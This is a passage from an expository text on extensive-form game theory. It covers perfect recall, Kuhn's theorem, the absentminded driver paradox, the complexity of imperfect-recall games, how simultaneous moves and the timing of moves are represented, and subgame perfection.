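Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger added a test that treats each action as the set of plays on which the player takes it. A player has perfect recall exactly when any two of their actions either have no play in common or one contains the other. In ordinary Kuhn's poker, "check with a Queen" contains six plays, and "call with a Queen" contains two of those six. If Player 1 forgets the card after checking, "call" contains one play for each of the six deals. It then shares two plays with "check with a Queen", but neither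 set contains the other. The nodes of any tree satisfy the same condition when each node is treated as the set of plays that pass through it, so under perfect recall a player's own actions are also arranged like a tree.

### What a player can lose track of

Ritzberger (1999) split perfect recall into three conditions in *Recall in extensive form games*, and Schlegel and Sun (2025) write them out formally in *Conditional Recall*. Information set J comes after information set I if some play passes through I and later through J.

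- **Players do not forget what they did.** A record of their own past actions would not split any of their information sets. A player who picks L or R, forgets which, and then picks l or r breaks this condition.
- **Players do not forget what they knew.** Any play they could rule out at I, they can still rule out at every J that comes after I. Player 1 breaks this condition by forgetting the card.
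- **Their own moves have an unambiguous order.** No information set comes after itself, and if K comes after J and J comes after I, then K comes after I.

The order becomes ambiguous if, for example, chance determines which of two information sets a player visits first and the player doesn't find out. Schlegel and Sun compare this to sending transactions to a blockchain without knowing what order the network will put them in. Absentmindedness also breaks the third condition, because an information set that a play visits twice comes after itself.

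### Kuhn's theorem

By Kuhn's theorem, every mixed strategy in a game with perfect recall has an equivalent behaviour strategy, and vice versa. Two strategies are equivalent if they lead to each terminal node with the same probability, whatever the other players do.

To see why, take a mixed strategy and a terminal node z. On the way to z, the player passes through information sets I₁, …, Iₘ and takes actions a₁, …, aₘ. Let wₖ be the total probability that the mixed strategy gives to pure strategies naming the first k of these actions, with w₀ = 1. The player's contribution to the probability of reaching z is wₘ, which we can write as

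wₘ = (w₁/w₀) · (w₂/w₁) · … · (wₘ/wₘ₋₁).

The behaviour strategy from the previous section's conversion takes aₖ at Iₖ with probability wₖ/wₖ₋₁, so it makes the same contribution. The difficulty is that a behaviour strategy has only one probability for each action at an information set, while this ratio might differ between the nodes of the set. Perfect recall removes the difficulty. All nodes of Iₖ have the same earlier information sets and actions, so they have the same weights. (The sequence form, a compact description of strategies, uses these weights directly.)

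Suppose Player 1's mixed strategy bets the Queen with probability 1/4, checks and then calls with probability 1/4, and checks and then folds with probability 1/2. The equivalent behaviour strategy checks with probability 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 and, if Player 2 bets, calls with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. This calling probability applies at both QJkb and QKkb because Player 1 took the same actions before reaching each.

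The opposite conversion, from behaviour to mixed strategies, requires only that no play passes through the same information set twice. Kuhn also showed that perfect recall is necessary for the full equivalence. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger report that Aumann extended part of the theorem to games with an infinite horizon in 1964, and that Schwarz proved in 1974 that perfect recall is necessary there too.

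The player who picks L or R and forgets shows what goes wrong. One mixed strategy plays (L, l) half the time and (R, r) half the time. Suppose a behaviour strategy picks L with probability p and l with probability q. To match the mixture, it must never produce (L, r) or (R, l), so

p(1 − q) = 0 and (1 − p)q = 0.

Both equations hold only if p and q are both 0 or both 1, in which case the player always reaches the same outcome. Choosing evenly both times gives each of the four outcomes probability 1/4. The proof's ratio for l is 1 at the node after L and 0 at the node after R, but a player who cannot tell these nodes apart must choose l with the same probability at both.

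A player without opponents gains nothing by mixing plans, because a mixture is never better than the best plan in it. John Isbell proved in 1957 that behaviour strategies don't help such a player either, unless the player is absentminded.

### The absentminded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who sits in a bar planning the trip home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). A driver who takes neither spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and on reaching one, the driver cannot remember whether there was another before it, so both decision nodes are in one information set.

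```
First intersection
 |-- exit .......................... 0
 |-- continue --> Second intersection
                   |-- exit ........ 4
                   |-- continue .... 1
```

The driver has two pure strategies. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. Neither ever gets the driver home, so no choice between them at the bar can do so. A driver who randomises separately at each intersection can get home. If the probability of continuing is p, the expected payoff is

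4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a coin at each intersection gives 5/4. Here a behaviour strategy achieves something that no mixed strategy can, which is the opposite of what happened in the example with L and R.

Piccione and Rubinstein claim that the driver will want to abandon this plan on the road. Over many trips with p = 2/3, the driver reaches the second intersection twice for every three visits to the first. On arriving at an intersection, the driver should therefore think that it is the first with probability 3/5. Suppose the driver now considers a new probability p for this intersection and any later one. The expected payoff is

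(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p).

At p = 2/3 this is 8/5, but at p = 1/3 it is 9/5, the maximum. The driver would now like to exit more often than planned, despite having the same tastes and having learned nothing, since reaching an intersection was certain all along. The only plan the driver would not want to change at an intersection is to continue with probability 4/9. At the bar, that plan is worth 32/27, less than the original plan's 4/3.

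The probability of 3/5 is open to dispute. One could instead take the probability of each complete trip and divide it equally among the intersections on that trip. The driver would then think it was the first intersection with probability 2/3, and would want to continue with probability 5/12, so the conflict would remain. Piccione and Rubinstein also show that this rule can cost money. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a forgetful person is woken once (heads) or twice (tails), and at each waking someone offers a bet that wins 1.10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Dividing equally gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the person accepts every time and loses 2 whenever the coin lands tails, an average loss of 0.45. Counting visits gives heads a probability of 1/3, and the person refuses. (Philosophers discuss nearly the same set-up as the Sleeping Beauty problem.)

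### Does the driver really have a reason to change plans?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver faces different considerations at the bar and on the road, but deny that this is inconsistent. They argue that a driver at one intersection can decide only what to do there and must take behaviour at the other as given. If that behaviour is p = 2/3, exiting now is worth (3/5)·0 + (2/5)·4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, so its expected value is (3/5)·2 + (2/5)·1 = 8/5. The driver therefore has no reason to deviate, and 2/3 is the only probability with this property.

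Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) survey the replies in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They accept that one could treat a driver's change of mind now as a single event that gives no evidence about what the driver will do later, but they say this is not the only possible assumption. They find it strange because the same driver will face an identical situation later.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, connect this disagreement to two theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, a player who deviates assumes that they do so only at the current node. Under evidential decision theory, the player concludes that they also deviate at every other visit to the same information set, earlier or later. In the driver's problem, both theories support the original plan. Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation falls between the two, because it applies the new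 probability to a later intersection but uses the old plan to calculate the chance of having passed an earlier one. This seems to be the source of the conflict. A driver who acted on the calculation at every intersection would continue with probability 1/3 and earn only 1 on average.

The asymmetry is not absurd, though, since people can often bind their future selves but never their past ones. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a computer program that tells the driver what to do at each intersection and lets the driver replace it with a different program for the rest of the trip. The driver could then change later actions without changing earlier ones.

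Causal reasoning can also accept a bad plan in other games. Tewolde and colleagues describe a longer highway with three identical intersections, where the expected payoff is 6c²e if the driver continues with probability c and exits with probability e. Only the third exit has a nonzero payoff. A driver who always exits gets 0 and cannot gain by continuing at just one intersection, since the next exit also gives 0. Continuing with probability 2/3 at every intersection would give an expected payoff of 8/9. In a single-player game, the best plan always passes the causal test, but a very bad plan can pass it too.

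Itzhak Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, blames the model. He argues that one can and should describe every decision problem so that no path meets an information set twice. The driver then becomes two agents, each equally likely to face the first intersection. If they continue with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is

2p + 2q − 3pq.

When q = 2/3, this is 4/3 for every p, so neither agent can gain by deviating, and p = q = 2/3 is the only equilibrium in which both behave alike. But the new game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which no plan in the original problem can achieve, because the driver has no way to give the two intersections different instructions. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as a sign that Gilboa has changed the problem. They also doubt that anyone on a highway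 thinks of themselves as two people. Gilboa's rule avoids the conflict by leaving out the kind of forgetting that makes the driver's situation unusual.

Joseph Halpern's reply, *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*, is closer to Piccione and Rubinstein's position. According to their survey, one of the tests he considers assumes that the driver reviews the plan only at the first intersection. The driver then maximises 4p − 3p² again and keeps the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption hard to justify, because a driver who reviews the plan and confirms it could just as well be at the second intersection. Halpern also proposes a richer model that can represent explicitly what players know about the strategy they are using. This matters because a driver who would always change plans and remember doing so could conclude, on remembering no change, that this is the first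 intersection. The tree doesn't show whether the driver would remember.

A conflict of this kind can also arise without absentmindedness. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a player sees the result of a chance move, stops or goes on, and then has to choose between left and right without remembering the result. Suppose the chance move is a fair coin toss with these payoffs:

| | Stop | Go on, then left | Go on, then right |
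|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Tails | 0 | −6 | 2 |

The best plan is to stop on heads, go on after tails and then choose right, for an average payoff of 2. But a player who sees heads would rather go on and choose left, for a payoff of 3. Pierpaolo Battigalli objected that a player cannot send a new instruction to a later self who won't know that anything has changed. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that an officer who can see the enemy may be unable to describe its position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire.

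No one in this debate offers the driver a better plan at the bar than continuing with probability 2/3, and Piccione and Rubinstein call committing to it the normative rule. Their narrower claim, that the tree omits details that matter once players can forget, holds up well. The tree doesn't specify when players decide, whether they can revise a plan, or what they remember about it.

### A forgetful player as a team

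Isbell suggested treating a player who forgets as an organisation whose members share the same interests but act at different times and places and cannot talk to each other. The organisation "forgets" when one member doesn't know what another saw or did, though no member has a bad memory. Bridge partners, for example, together form a player who knows one hand when making one bid and a different hand when making the next.

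*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact correspondence between a team and a single forgetful player, for two-sided games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A team becomes one player when a single coordinator takes over all the members' information sets. A forgetful player becomes a team when each information set is assigned to a different member and the payoff is divided equally. The tree stays the same in both directions. A behaviour strategy for the single player corresponds to team members who randomise independently, and a mixed strategy corresponds to members who agree on a joint random plan before the game.

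The difference can be large. In one of their examples, chance picks 0 or 1 and shows it only to Ann, who then publicly announces 0 or 1. Her partner Bob and their opponent Carl each guess the number. The team wins 1 if Bob is right and Carl is wrong, and otherwise loses 1. If Ann and Bob cannot coordinate in advance, anything Ann reveals to Bob she also reveals to Carl, and the most the team can guarantee is an average of −1/2. If they secretly toss a coin beforehand to decide whether Ann will tell the truth or lie, Bob always knows the number and Carl learns nothing, so the team averages 0.

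Whether mixed strategies make sense therefore depends on what situation the tree represents. Teammates can easily agree on a plan in advance, but a single person with a bad memory would have to remember the result of the coin toss, and could just as easily remember the number instead.

According to *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), restoring one player's memory can leave every player far worse off. Players might even want to forget. In Schlegel and Sun's example, an inventor won't show an idea to a buyer who could reject it and use it anyway, and the buyer won't pay without seeing it. If the buyer can commit to forgetting the idea after rejecting it, the inventor can safely show it.

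### Games with no equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees every finite game an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and with perfect recall Kuhn's theorem turns it into an equilibrium in behaviour strategies. In 2008, Philipp Wichardt published a game with imperfect recall that has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Tewolde and colleagues retell a version of it as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle, forgets the choice, and picks again just before kicking. If the two choices differ, the kick fails. Otherwise, the goalkeeper has to guess the side.

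Suppose the shooter gets 2 for a goal, 0 for a save and −1 for a failed kick, and the goalkeeper gets the negative of the shooter's payoff. There are three cases.

- If the goalkeeper jumps left more than half the time, the shooter's only best reply is to choose right twice. The goalkeeper should then always jump right.
- If the goalkeeper jumps right more than half the time, the same argument applies with the sides reversed.
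- If the goalkeeper jumps each way half the time, a matched kick is worth 1 on average and a failed one −1. The shooter must avoid failed kicks, which with independent choices means always choosing the same side. The goalkeeper should then always jump to that side.

No combination of behaviour strategies is an equilibrium. If the shooter makes each choice independently, the shooter can guarantee only 0. With a mixed strategy, the shooter can guarantee 1 by playing left twice half the time and right twice half the time. This strategy and a goalkeeper who guesses evenly form an equilibrium.

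### How hard are these games to solve?

The driver's expected payoff is a polynomial in p. In general, a player's expected payoff is always a polynomial in the probabilities of their behaviour strategy, and absentmindedness produces powers such as p². Conversely, a polynomial can be turned into a one-player game with that expected payoff. For example, suppose the player continues with probabilities x, y and z at information sets X, Y and Z. To get the expected payoff 2x²y − 3xyz, chance first chooses between two branches with equal probability. On one branch, continuing twice at X and once at Y gives a payoff of 4. On the other, continuing once each at X, Y and Z gives a payoff of −6. Every other outcome gives 0.

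Finding a forgetful player's best plan is as hard as finding the maximum of a polynomial. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It remains hard even if a small fixed error is acceptable. One-player games are easy to solve when the player has perfect recall, and *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) characterises the polynomials that come from such games. Tewolde and colleagues proved that, in two-player zero-sum games with forgetful players, deciding whether an equilibrium in behaviour strategies exists is, as far as anyone knows, harder than finding one forgetful player's best plan.

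Some researchers look for an equilibrium instead of the best plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies equilibria in which the player has no reason to change the plan at any single decision point, given the rest of the plan. Under the causal reading, every game has such an equilibrium, and in one-player games computers can find a good approximation quickly. An equilibrium may still be a poor plan, as the example of the driver on the longer highway shows.

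*Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) converts games without absentmindedness into equivalent games in which players forget only their own past actions. Fast algorithms can handle this milder kind of forgetting in one-player games. One of the paper's techniques changes the order of a player's actions. The converted game can be exponentially larger than the original.

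Carminati and colleagues replace a forgetful player with a coordinator who has perfect recall. The coordinator knows only what all the team's members know in common, and tells each member in advance what to do for every private observation they might have. The coordinator remembers these instructions, so one who prescribed L can go on to prescribe l. The new tree can be much larger than the original. In a three-player version of Kuhn's poker with eight ranks of card and two players on a team, it grows from 8,401 nodes to 617,929,873. Merging the repeated parts of the team's decisions represents those decisions as a graph with about 15.6 million edges.

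This method works best when each teammate knows little that the others don't. On a poker game with 1.3 million nodes but few possible private hands, it took about half a minute, while an earlier method had not finished after six hours. On three-player Kuhn poker with twelve ranks, it ran out of memory, while the earlier method finished in about a second.

Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, work with the polynomials directly. Their method looks for proofs that a payoff can never exceed some number, built from squares, which are never negative. For the driver, one line is enough:

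4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)².

The right-hand side is never negative, so no plan has an expected payoff above 4/3. Larger games need longer expressions, which the method searches in stages. In one-player games without absentmindedness, it reaches the exact answer at a stage that depends on the number of information sets. With several players, it either converges to an equilibrium in behaviour strategies or proves that none exists.

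*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first set of test problems for one forgetful player. Some of the 61 problems resemble the game Battleship with a player who remembers hits but not misses. Others involve an AI agent that cannot tell whether it is in a test or in real use. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished on only 28% of the problems. Regret matching, which gives more probability to actions that would have done better so far, settled on a stable plan in up to 90% of them, and its plans were usually at least as good as those of other methods. On the smaller problems where the best plan is known, regret matching generally found it, but the paper also gives a game in which the method stops arbitrarily far from the best plan.

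## How are simultaneous moves and the timing of moves represented?

In the trees so far, only one player moves at each node, but in rock-paper-scissors both players show their hands at once. The standard way to represent this is to have one player move first in the tree and group the other player's resulting nodes into one information set, so the second player chooses without knowing the first move.

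```
Player 1
 |-- rock -----> Player 2*   rock (0, 0)    paper (-1, 1)   scissors (1, -1)
 |-- paper ----> Player 2*   rock (1, -1)   paper (0, 0)    scissors (-1, 1)
 |-- scissors -> Player 2*   rock (-1, 1)   paper (1, -1)   scissors (0, 0)

* These three nodes form one information set.
```

Player 2 cannot tell the three starred nodes apart and so has only three pure strategies. Player 1 also has three, so the strategic form is a 3×3 table. If Player 2 could see Player 1's hand, each starred node would be its own information set, and Player 2 would have 27 pure strategies, one of which always wins.

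Drawing the tree with Player 2 at the root changes none of this. Player 1 then has the information set with three nodes, each player still has three pure strategies, and every pair of strategies gives the same payoffs. Both orders therefore give the same table and the same Nash equilibria. (Swapping hidden moves is one of several changes to a tree that leave the strategic form alone, and *When do two different trees describe the same game?* covers the others.)

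The order of moves in such a tree doesn't have to match the order of events. The tree above fits two people who show their hands together, and also two people who post sealed choices a week apart, whoever posts first. Von Neumann and Morgenstern deliberately built the extensive form on information and dismissed clock time as irrelevant. *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* (Rapoport, 1997) explains that they distinguished priority in time from priority in information. If a player knows the result of a move, that move must have come earlier, but an earlier move need not be known. Priority in information also need not be transitive. Player 3 may know Player 2's move, and Player 2 may know Player 1's, while Player 3 doesn't know Player 1's.

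### Several players at one node

The other way to represent simultaneous moves is to let several players choose at the same node, as Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger do. Both players of rock-paper-scissors then choose at the root, and their combined choices select the next node. If RP is the outcome where Player 1 plays rock and Player 2 plays paper, then Player 1's "rock" is the set of outcomes {RR, RP, RS} and Player 2's "paper" is {RP, PP, SP}. The two sets overlap only in RP, so the game ends there. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook achieves the same effect with histories, which are sequences, by letting one step be a list of actions, one for each player who moves.

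Letting several players move at the same node reduces the number of nodes only modestly. Rock-paper-scissors needs 10 nodes instead of 13, and a vote among ten people with two options each needs 1,025 instead of 2,047. More usefully, nobody has to pick an arbitrary order for the moves. If the players repeat rock-paper-scissors and see each result, every information set has one node, which correctly shows that they know everything about the earlier rounds. The usual definition of perfect information then needs an extra condition, that only one player moves at each node. Otherwise rock-paper-scissors would count as a game of perfect information, although neither player sees the other's current choice.

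### Does it matter who went first if nobody saw the move?

Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but Player 1 prefers a concert and Player 2 prefers a football match. They choose separately, with these payoffs:

| | Player 2: concert | Player 2: match |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: concert | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: match | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Game theorists call this game the Battle of the Sexes. Going to the concert together and going to the match together are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player randomises, choosing their own favourite two times in three, and gets an average payoff of only 2/3. If information is all that matters, telling the players that Player 1 chooses first, without revealing the choice, should make no difference.

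The order of moves does seem to affect how people play. Hammond (2007), in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance*, lists experiments in which the first mover's favourite equilibrium occurred more often than the other, whichever player moved first. In one of them, *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) also let one player take a guaranteed payoff instead of playing. That option changed play too, partly because the asymmetry between the players made one outcome stand out. Güth, Huck and Rapoport (1998), in *The limitations of the positional order effect*, asked whether a known order could also support silent threats or non-equilibrium outcomes. Hammond criticises one of their experiments that allowed messages, because the instructions said that one player "learns about" the other's decision, which gave people little reason to suspect a false message.

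Rapoport ran three experiments with larger groups. In each, people knew their place in the order but not what anyone before them had done.

In the first, 45 students at the University of Haifa played in groups of five. Each asked for an amount from a common pool of unknown size. If the requests added up to more than the pool, everybody got nothing. The table shows the average requests when the pool was equally likely to have any size from 0 to 1,000. The second row comes from an earlier study with the same procedure, in which players saw the previous requests. The last two rows show the equilibrium requests of players who care only about their expected earnings.

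| Place in the order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier requests hidden | 182 | 164 | 154 | 117 | 121 |
| Earlier requests visible | 205 | 170 | 150 | 115 | 125 |
| Equilibrium, hidden | 167 | 167 | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| Equilibrium, visible | 500 | 250 | 125 | 63 | 31 |

Players who moved later asked for less, even though they had not seen the earlier requests. They also expected earlier players to have behaved the same way. Their estimates of what later players would ask for did not depend on their own position, which suggested to Rapoport that they were thinking about the game's past and not its future.

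The second experiment had 70 students at the Technion in Haifa. Each could keep six shekels or give them up, and if at least four people in a group of seven gave up their money, everyone received twelve. When the choices are visible, the first three players should keep their money and leave the last four to contribute. When the choices were hidden, students contributed in 19% of decisions in the first three positions and 39% in the last three. Every student played both early and late, so Rapoport could compare their choices. In about two thirds of these comparisons the student made the same choice both times, in 28% they kept the money early and contributed late, as predicted, and in the rest they did the reverse.

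The third experiment was a three-person version of the evening out. Thirty-six students at Baylor University each chose one of three options. If all three people in a group chose the same option, they earned 10, 6 and 2 dollars, with a different person earning the most under each option. Otherwise they earned nothing. People chose the first mover's favourite 63% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had ignored the order and chosen evenly. Fourteen people made this choice in at least 17 of 20 rounds, while others ignored the order.

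### What the experiments imply for the tree

The third experiment is consistent with equilibrium theory. Agreeing on the first mover's favourite is one of the game's equilibria, and the payoff table doesn't determine which equilibrium people will reach. The order of moves gave them a way to choose one. This could also explain the second experiment, because that game has 35 equilibria in which exactly four people pay.

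The common pool is harder to explain in this way. When its size ranges from 0 to 1,000, each player's best request is half of what the others leave of the 1,000. All five requests must then be equal, so a known order has no other worthwhile equilibrium in pure strategies to select. Yet the effect was clear there. It was weak and statistically insignificant when the pool was known to be exactly 500, although any division of 500 is then an equilibrium and a cue could have helped. (An equal split of 100 each is probably obvious enough without one.)

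Rapoport suggests that people may use the order of moves as a cue to coordinate, or that information sets may fail to capture what people learn from knowing the order. The second possibility would be a more serious problem, but the formalism can mostly accommodate it. An information set lists the nodes that the rules allow, and knowing who went first rules out none of them. That knowledge changes what players believe about those nodes, but the tree does not represent beliefs. Still, the experiments show that people distinguish between trees that the standard theory treats as equivalent.

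Hammond argues that it can be rational to do so. Suppose Player 1 could talk to Player 2 between the two moves. Player 1 would do best to choose the concert, say so, and be believed. If both players can work this out in advance, the conversation doesn't need to happen. But Player 2 needs a reason to believe the imagined message. Hammond proves that talk alone eliminates no equilibrium, because Player 2 can always ignore it, so the argument needs an extra condition about which messages are credible.

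In *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*, Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) tested virtual observability, the idea that people act as if they had observed the first move even when it is hidden. They varied the order of hidden moves in bargaining and in a coordination game where all players prefer the same equilibrium. If knowing who goes first only helped people choose between equilibria, it should not change play in this coordination game. The order had a small effect on play in both games. In their 1996 working paper, Weber and colleagues took this as evidence for virtual observability over equilibrium selection, but the effect is too small to support that conclusion strongly.

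Trees usually represent simultaneous moves by placing one player's move first and hiding it from the other, which makes it hard to distinguish truly simultaneous moves from hidden sequential ones. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* objects that this gives one simultaneous game two trees, depending on whose move comes first, and that the choice between them may affect which equilibrium players find natural. A modeller who thinks the order matters could put truly simultaneous choices at one node and use the hidden-move tree only when everyone knows who goes first. Equilibrium theory would still treat the two representations alike.

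### Games that a clock would spoil

Players can also learn from the time which node the game has reached. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two players moves first. Each player guesses whether they are first or second, and wins 1 for a correct guess.

```
Coin
 |-- heads --> Player 1 guesses --> Player 2 guesses
 |-- tails --> Player 2 guesses --> Player 1 guesses
```

Neither player learns anything before guessing, so each has a single information set and wins half the time whatever they guess. Each moves only once, so the game has perfect recall. But if a referee tosses the coin at noon, asks one player at 12:01 and the other at 12:02, and the players know this schedule, each can work out the answer by checking the time.

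Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2015), in *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games*, show that no schedule solves this problem. They assign each node a time at least one unit later than the node before it, and call a timing exact if all nodes in an information set have the same time. In the coin game, an exact timing would require Player 1's time to be earlier than Player 2's on the heads branch and later on the tails branch. Random times don't help, because to reveal nothing they would need the same distribution, and therefore the same average, at every node of an information set. The averages would then have to meet the same contradictory requirements.

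Both players could guess at the same moment after the toss, but only because neither guess affects what happens next. If the second player guesses only when the first was right, the guesses have to happen in order. Having the players submit complete strategies in advance would also avoid the timing problem, but Jakobsen and colleagues reject this because it departs from the natural meaning of the tree and would make games with forgetful players just as easy to run.

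One can test whether a game has an exact timing by merging each information set into a single point and keeping the arrows from earlier moves to later ones. An exact timing exists if and only if the arrows never form a loop. The coin game has a loop, because arrows run from Player 1 to Player 2 and back. Kuhn's poker has none, because its arrows run from Player 1's first turn to Player 2 and then to Player 1's second turn. The absentminded driver's information set has an arrow to itself, which is also a loop, and a driver with a watch could tell the two exits apart. A computer can run the test in time proportional to the size of the tree.

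Selten's homework game also meets this definition. The student can decide at time 0, the dog at time 1 and the teacher at time 2, even if the student skipped the homework and the dog had nothing to do. The game fails the stricter definition used by Carminati and colleagues, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that all nodes in an information set come after the same number of moves.

The game theorist Jörgen Weibull argued that games whose information sets can be ordered in time are the natural setting for sequential equilibrium. Kreps and Ramey's troublesome example, in which a player must respond to strategies that don't fit that player's beliefs, works only because its information sets have no such order.

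### Hiding the time approximately

A referee can still run the coin game almost faithfully by starting at a random time. The referee draws a number from 1 to 100, asks the first player at that minute and the second a minute later. A player asked at minute 1 must be first, and a player asked at minute 101 must be second. A player asked at any other minute is equally likely to be first or second. In 98 of the 100 cases, neither player learns anything about the order, and a player with a watch guesses it correctly 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. Spreading the start over more minutes brings this as close to 50% as the referee likes.

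This matters in experiments with real people. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023), for example, studies how people contribute when they see part of what others gave but are unsure of their place in the sequence.

Jakobsen and colleagues prove that every game has approximate timings of this kind. They measure how much the timing reveals by a number ε, the largest difference between any two nodes of an information set in the probability of any set of observed times. In the coin game above, ε is 1/100. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and players have perfect recall, a player who moves at most m times gains at most mε from seeing a clock.

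An approximate timing can take extremely long. Suppose a game has three players and six turns, and chance secretly assigns the players to three different roles. One role takes turns 1 and 6, another takes turns 2 and 3, and the third takes turns 4 and 5. Players know how many turns they have had but not their role. The player who moves first and last waits longer between turns than the other two players combined, so a long wait suggests to a player that they have that role. To hide this information, the referee has to vary the waits over an enormous range, so that a wait of any given length is almost equally likely in each role. For ε = 1/100, some runs of the game must last at least 2⁵⁰ units of time, which is about 36 million years if a unit is one second.

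With more turns, players can also compare the lengths of their waits, and then the ratios between those lengths. For any number r, Jakobsen and colleagues construct a game with 16r + 3 players, each moving at most 3r times. For small enough ε, the time this game requires is at least a tower of r twos with 1/ε on top. A tower of two twos with 10 on top is 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

Less accurate clocks don't remove the difficulty. If a referee can make time seem faster or slower to the players by up to some fixed factor, there are still games that need towers of any height. If the possible distortion grows without limit over longer intervals, every game has an exact timing. (Jakobsen and colleagues note that relativity offers another way out, since players who travelled at different speeds would age differently, provided they couldn't feel the acceleration.)

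Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that a game without an exact timing cannot model any real strategic situation. That seems too strong for the coin game, which a referee can imitate closely in under two hours, or run exactly if the players have no sense of time. The conclusion is much more convincing for games where the time needed for a close imitation grows as a tower of exponentials. Jakobsen and colleagues also suggest a use in designing security protocols, where the time at which a participant receives a message may reveal information that the message itself conceals.

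## When do two different trees describe the same game?

A firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can start a price war, which costs each firm 1, or accommodate the newcomer, which earns each firm 1.

```
Entrant
 |-- stay out ..................... (0, 2)
 |-- enter --> Incumbent
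                |-- fight ......... (-1, -1)
                |-- accommodate ... (1, 1)
```

Each firm has two pure strategies, so the strategic form has four cells.

| | Incumbent: fight | Incumbent: accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant: stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Entrant: enter | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The table has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight, and this plan does not lower the incumbent's payoff because nobody enters.

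Only the first equilibrium remains when we reason backward from the end of the tree. Once the entrant is in the market, fighting gives the incumbent −1 and accommodating gives 1, so the incumbent will accommodate. An entrant who foresees this will enter. The threat to fight is not credible, but the definition of Nash equilibrium does not exclude it.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, applies the same reasoning to meritless lawsuits that plaintiffs file in the hope of a settlement. A plaintiff's threat to go to trial is not credible if the trial would cost more than the plaintiff could win. But a plaintiff who has already paid the lawyer may have nothing more to lose, which makes the threat credible.

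### Subgames

Reinhard Selten turned this reasoning into a definition in a 1965 article on competition between a few firms. A subgame consists of a node and everything that comes after it, provided that the node is alone in its information set and no information set has nodes both inside and outside the subgame. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a combination of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the part that starts at the incumbent's node, and "Stay out, fight" is not a Nash equilibrium in the smaller one.

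The following game, with different payoffs, shows why an information set must not be cut. The entrant can build a small or large plant, and the incumbent sees the entry but not the size of the plant.

```
Entrant
 |-- stay out ...................................... (3, 3)
 |-- small plant --> Incumbent*   fight (0, 1)   share (0, 0)
 |-- large plant --> Incumbent*   fight (1, 0)   share (5, 1)

* These two nodes form one information set.
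```

The incumbent should fight a small entrant and share the market with a large one. If we treated the part of the tree after "small plant" as a separate game, its incumbent would know the size and would fight. The real incumbent doesn't know the size, so its best choice depends on how likely each plant is, and that part of the tree doesn't include those probabilities. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. One of them is "stay out, fight", which gives each firm 3.

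Subgame perfection is weak in games with hidden moves. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature and renamed the old concept "subgame perfect". His new perfect equilibrium must withstand a small chance of mistakes at every information set, including those in parts of the tree that contain no smaller subgame.

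Suppose the incumbent in the first game has to decide whether to fight before learning whether anyone has entered. The payoff table, or strategic form, is the same, but the tree now has no smaller subgame, so "stay out, fight" is subgame perfect. Because the table doesn't determine which equilibria are subgame perfect, Selten judged it an inadequate representation of the tree for finding them. He proposed an "agent normal form" instead, a table in which a separate agent makes the choice at each information set.

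### Thompson's four transformations

Many different trees can have the same payoff table. One can turn any table into a tree in which the players choose whole strategies simultaneously (MIT OpenCourseWare). In a 1952 RAND memorandum, *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, F. B. Thompson worked out exactly when two trees have the same table.

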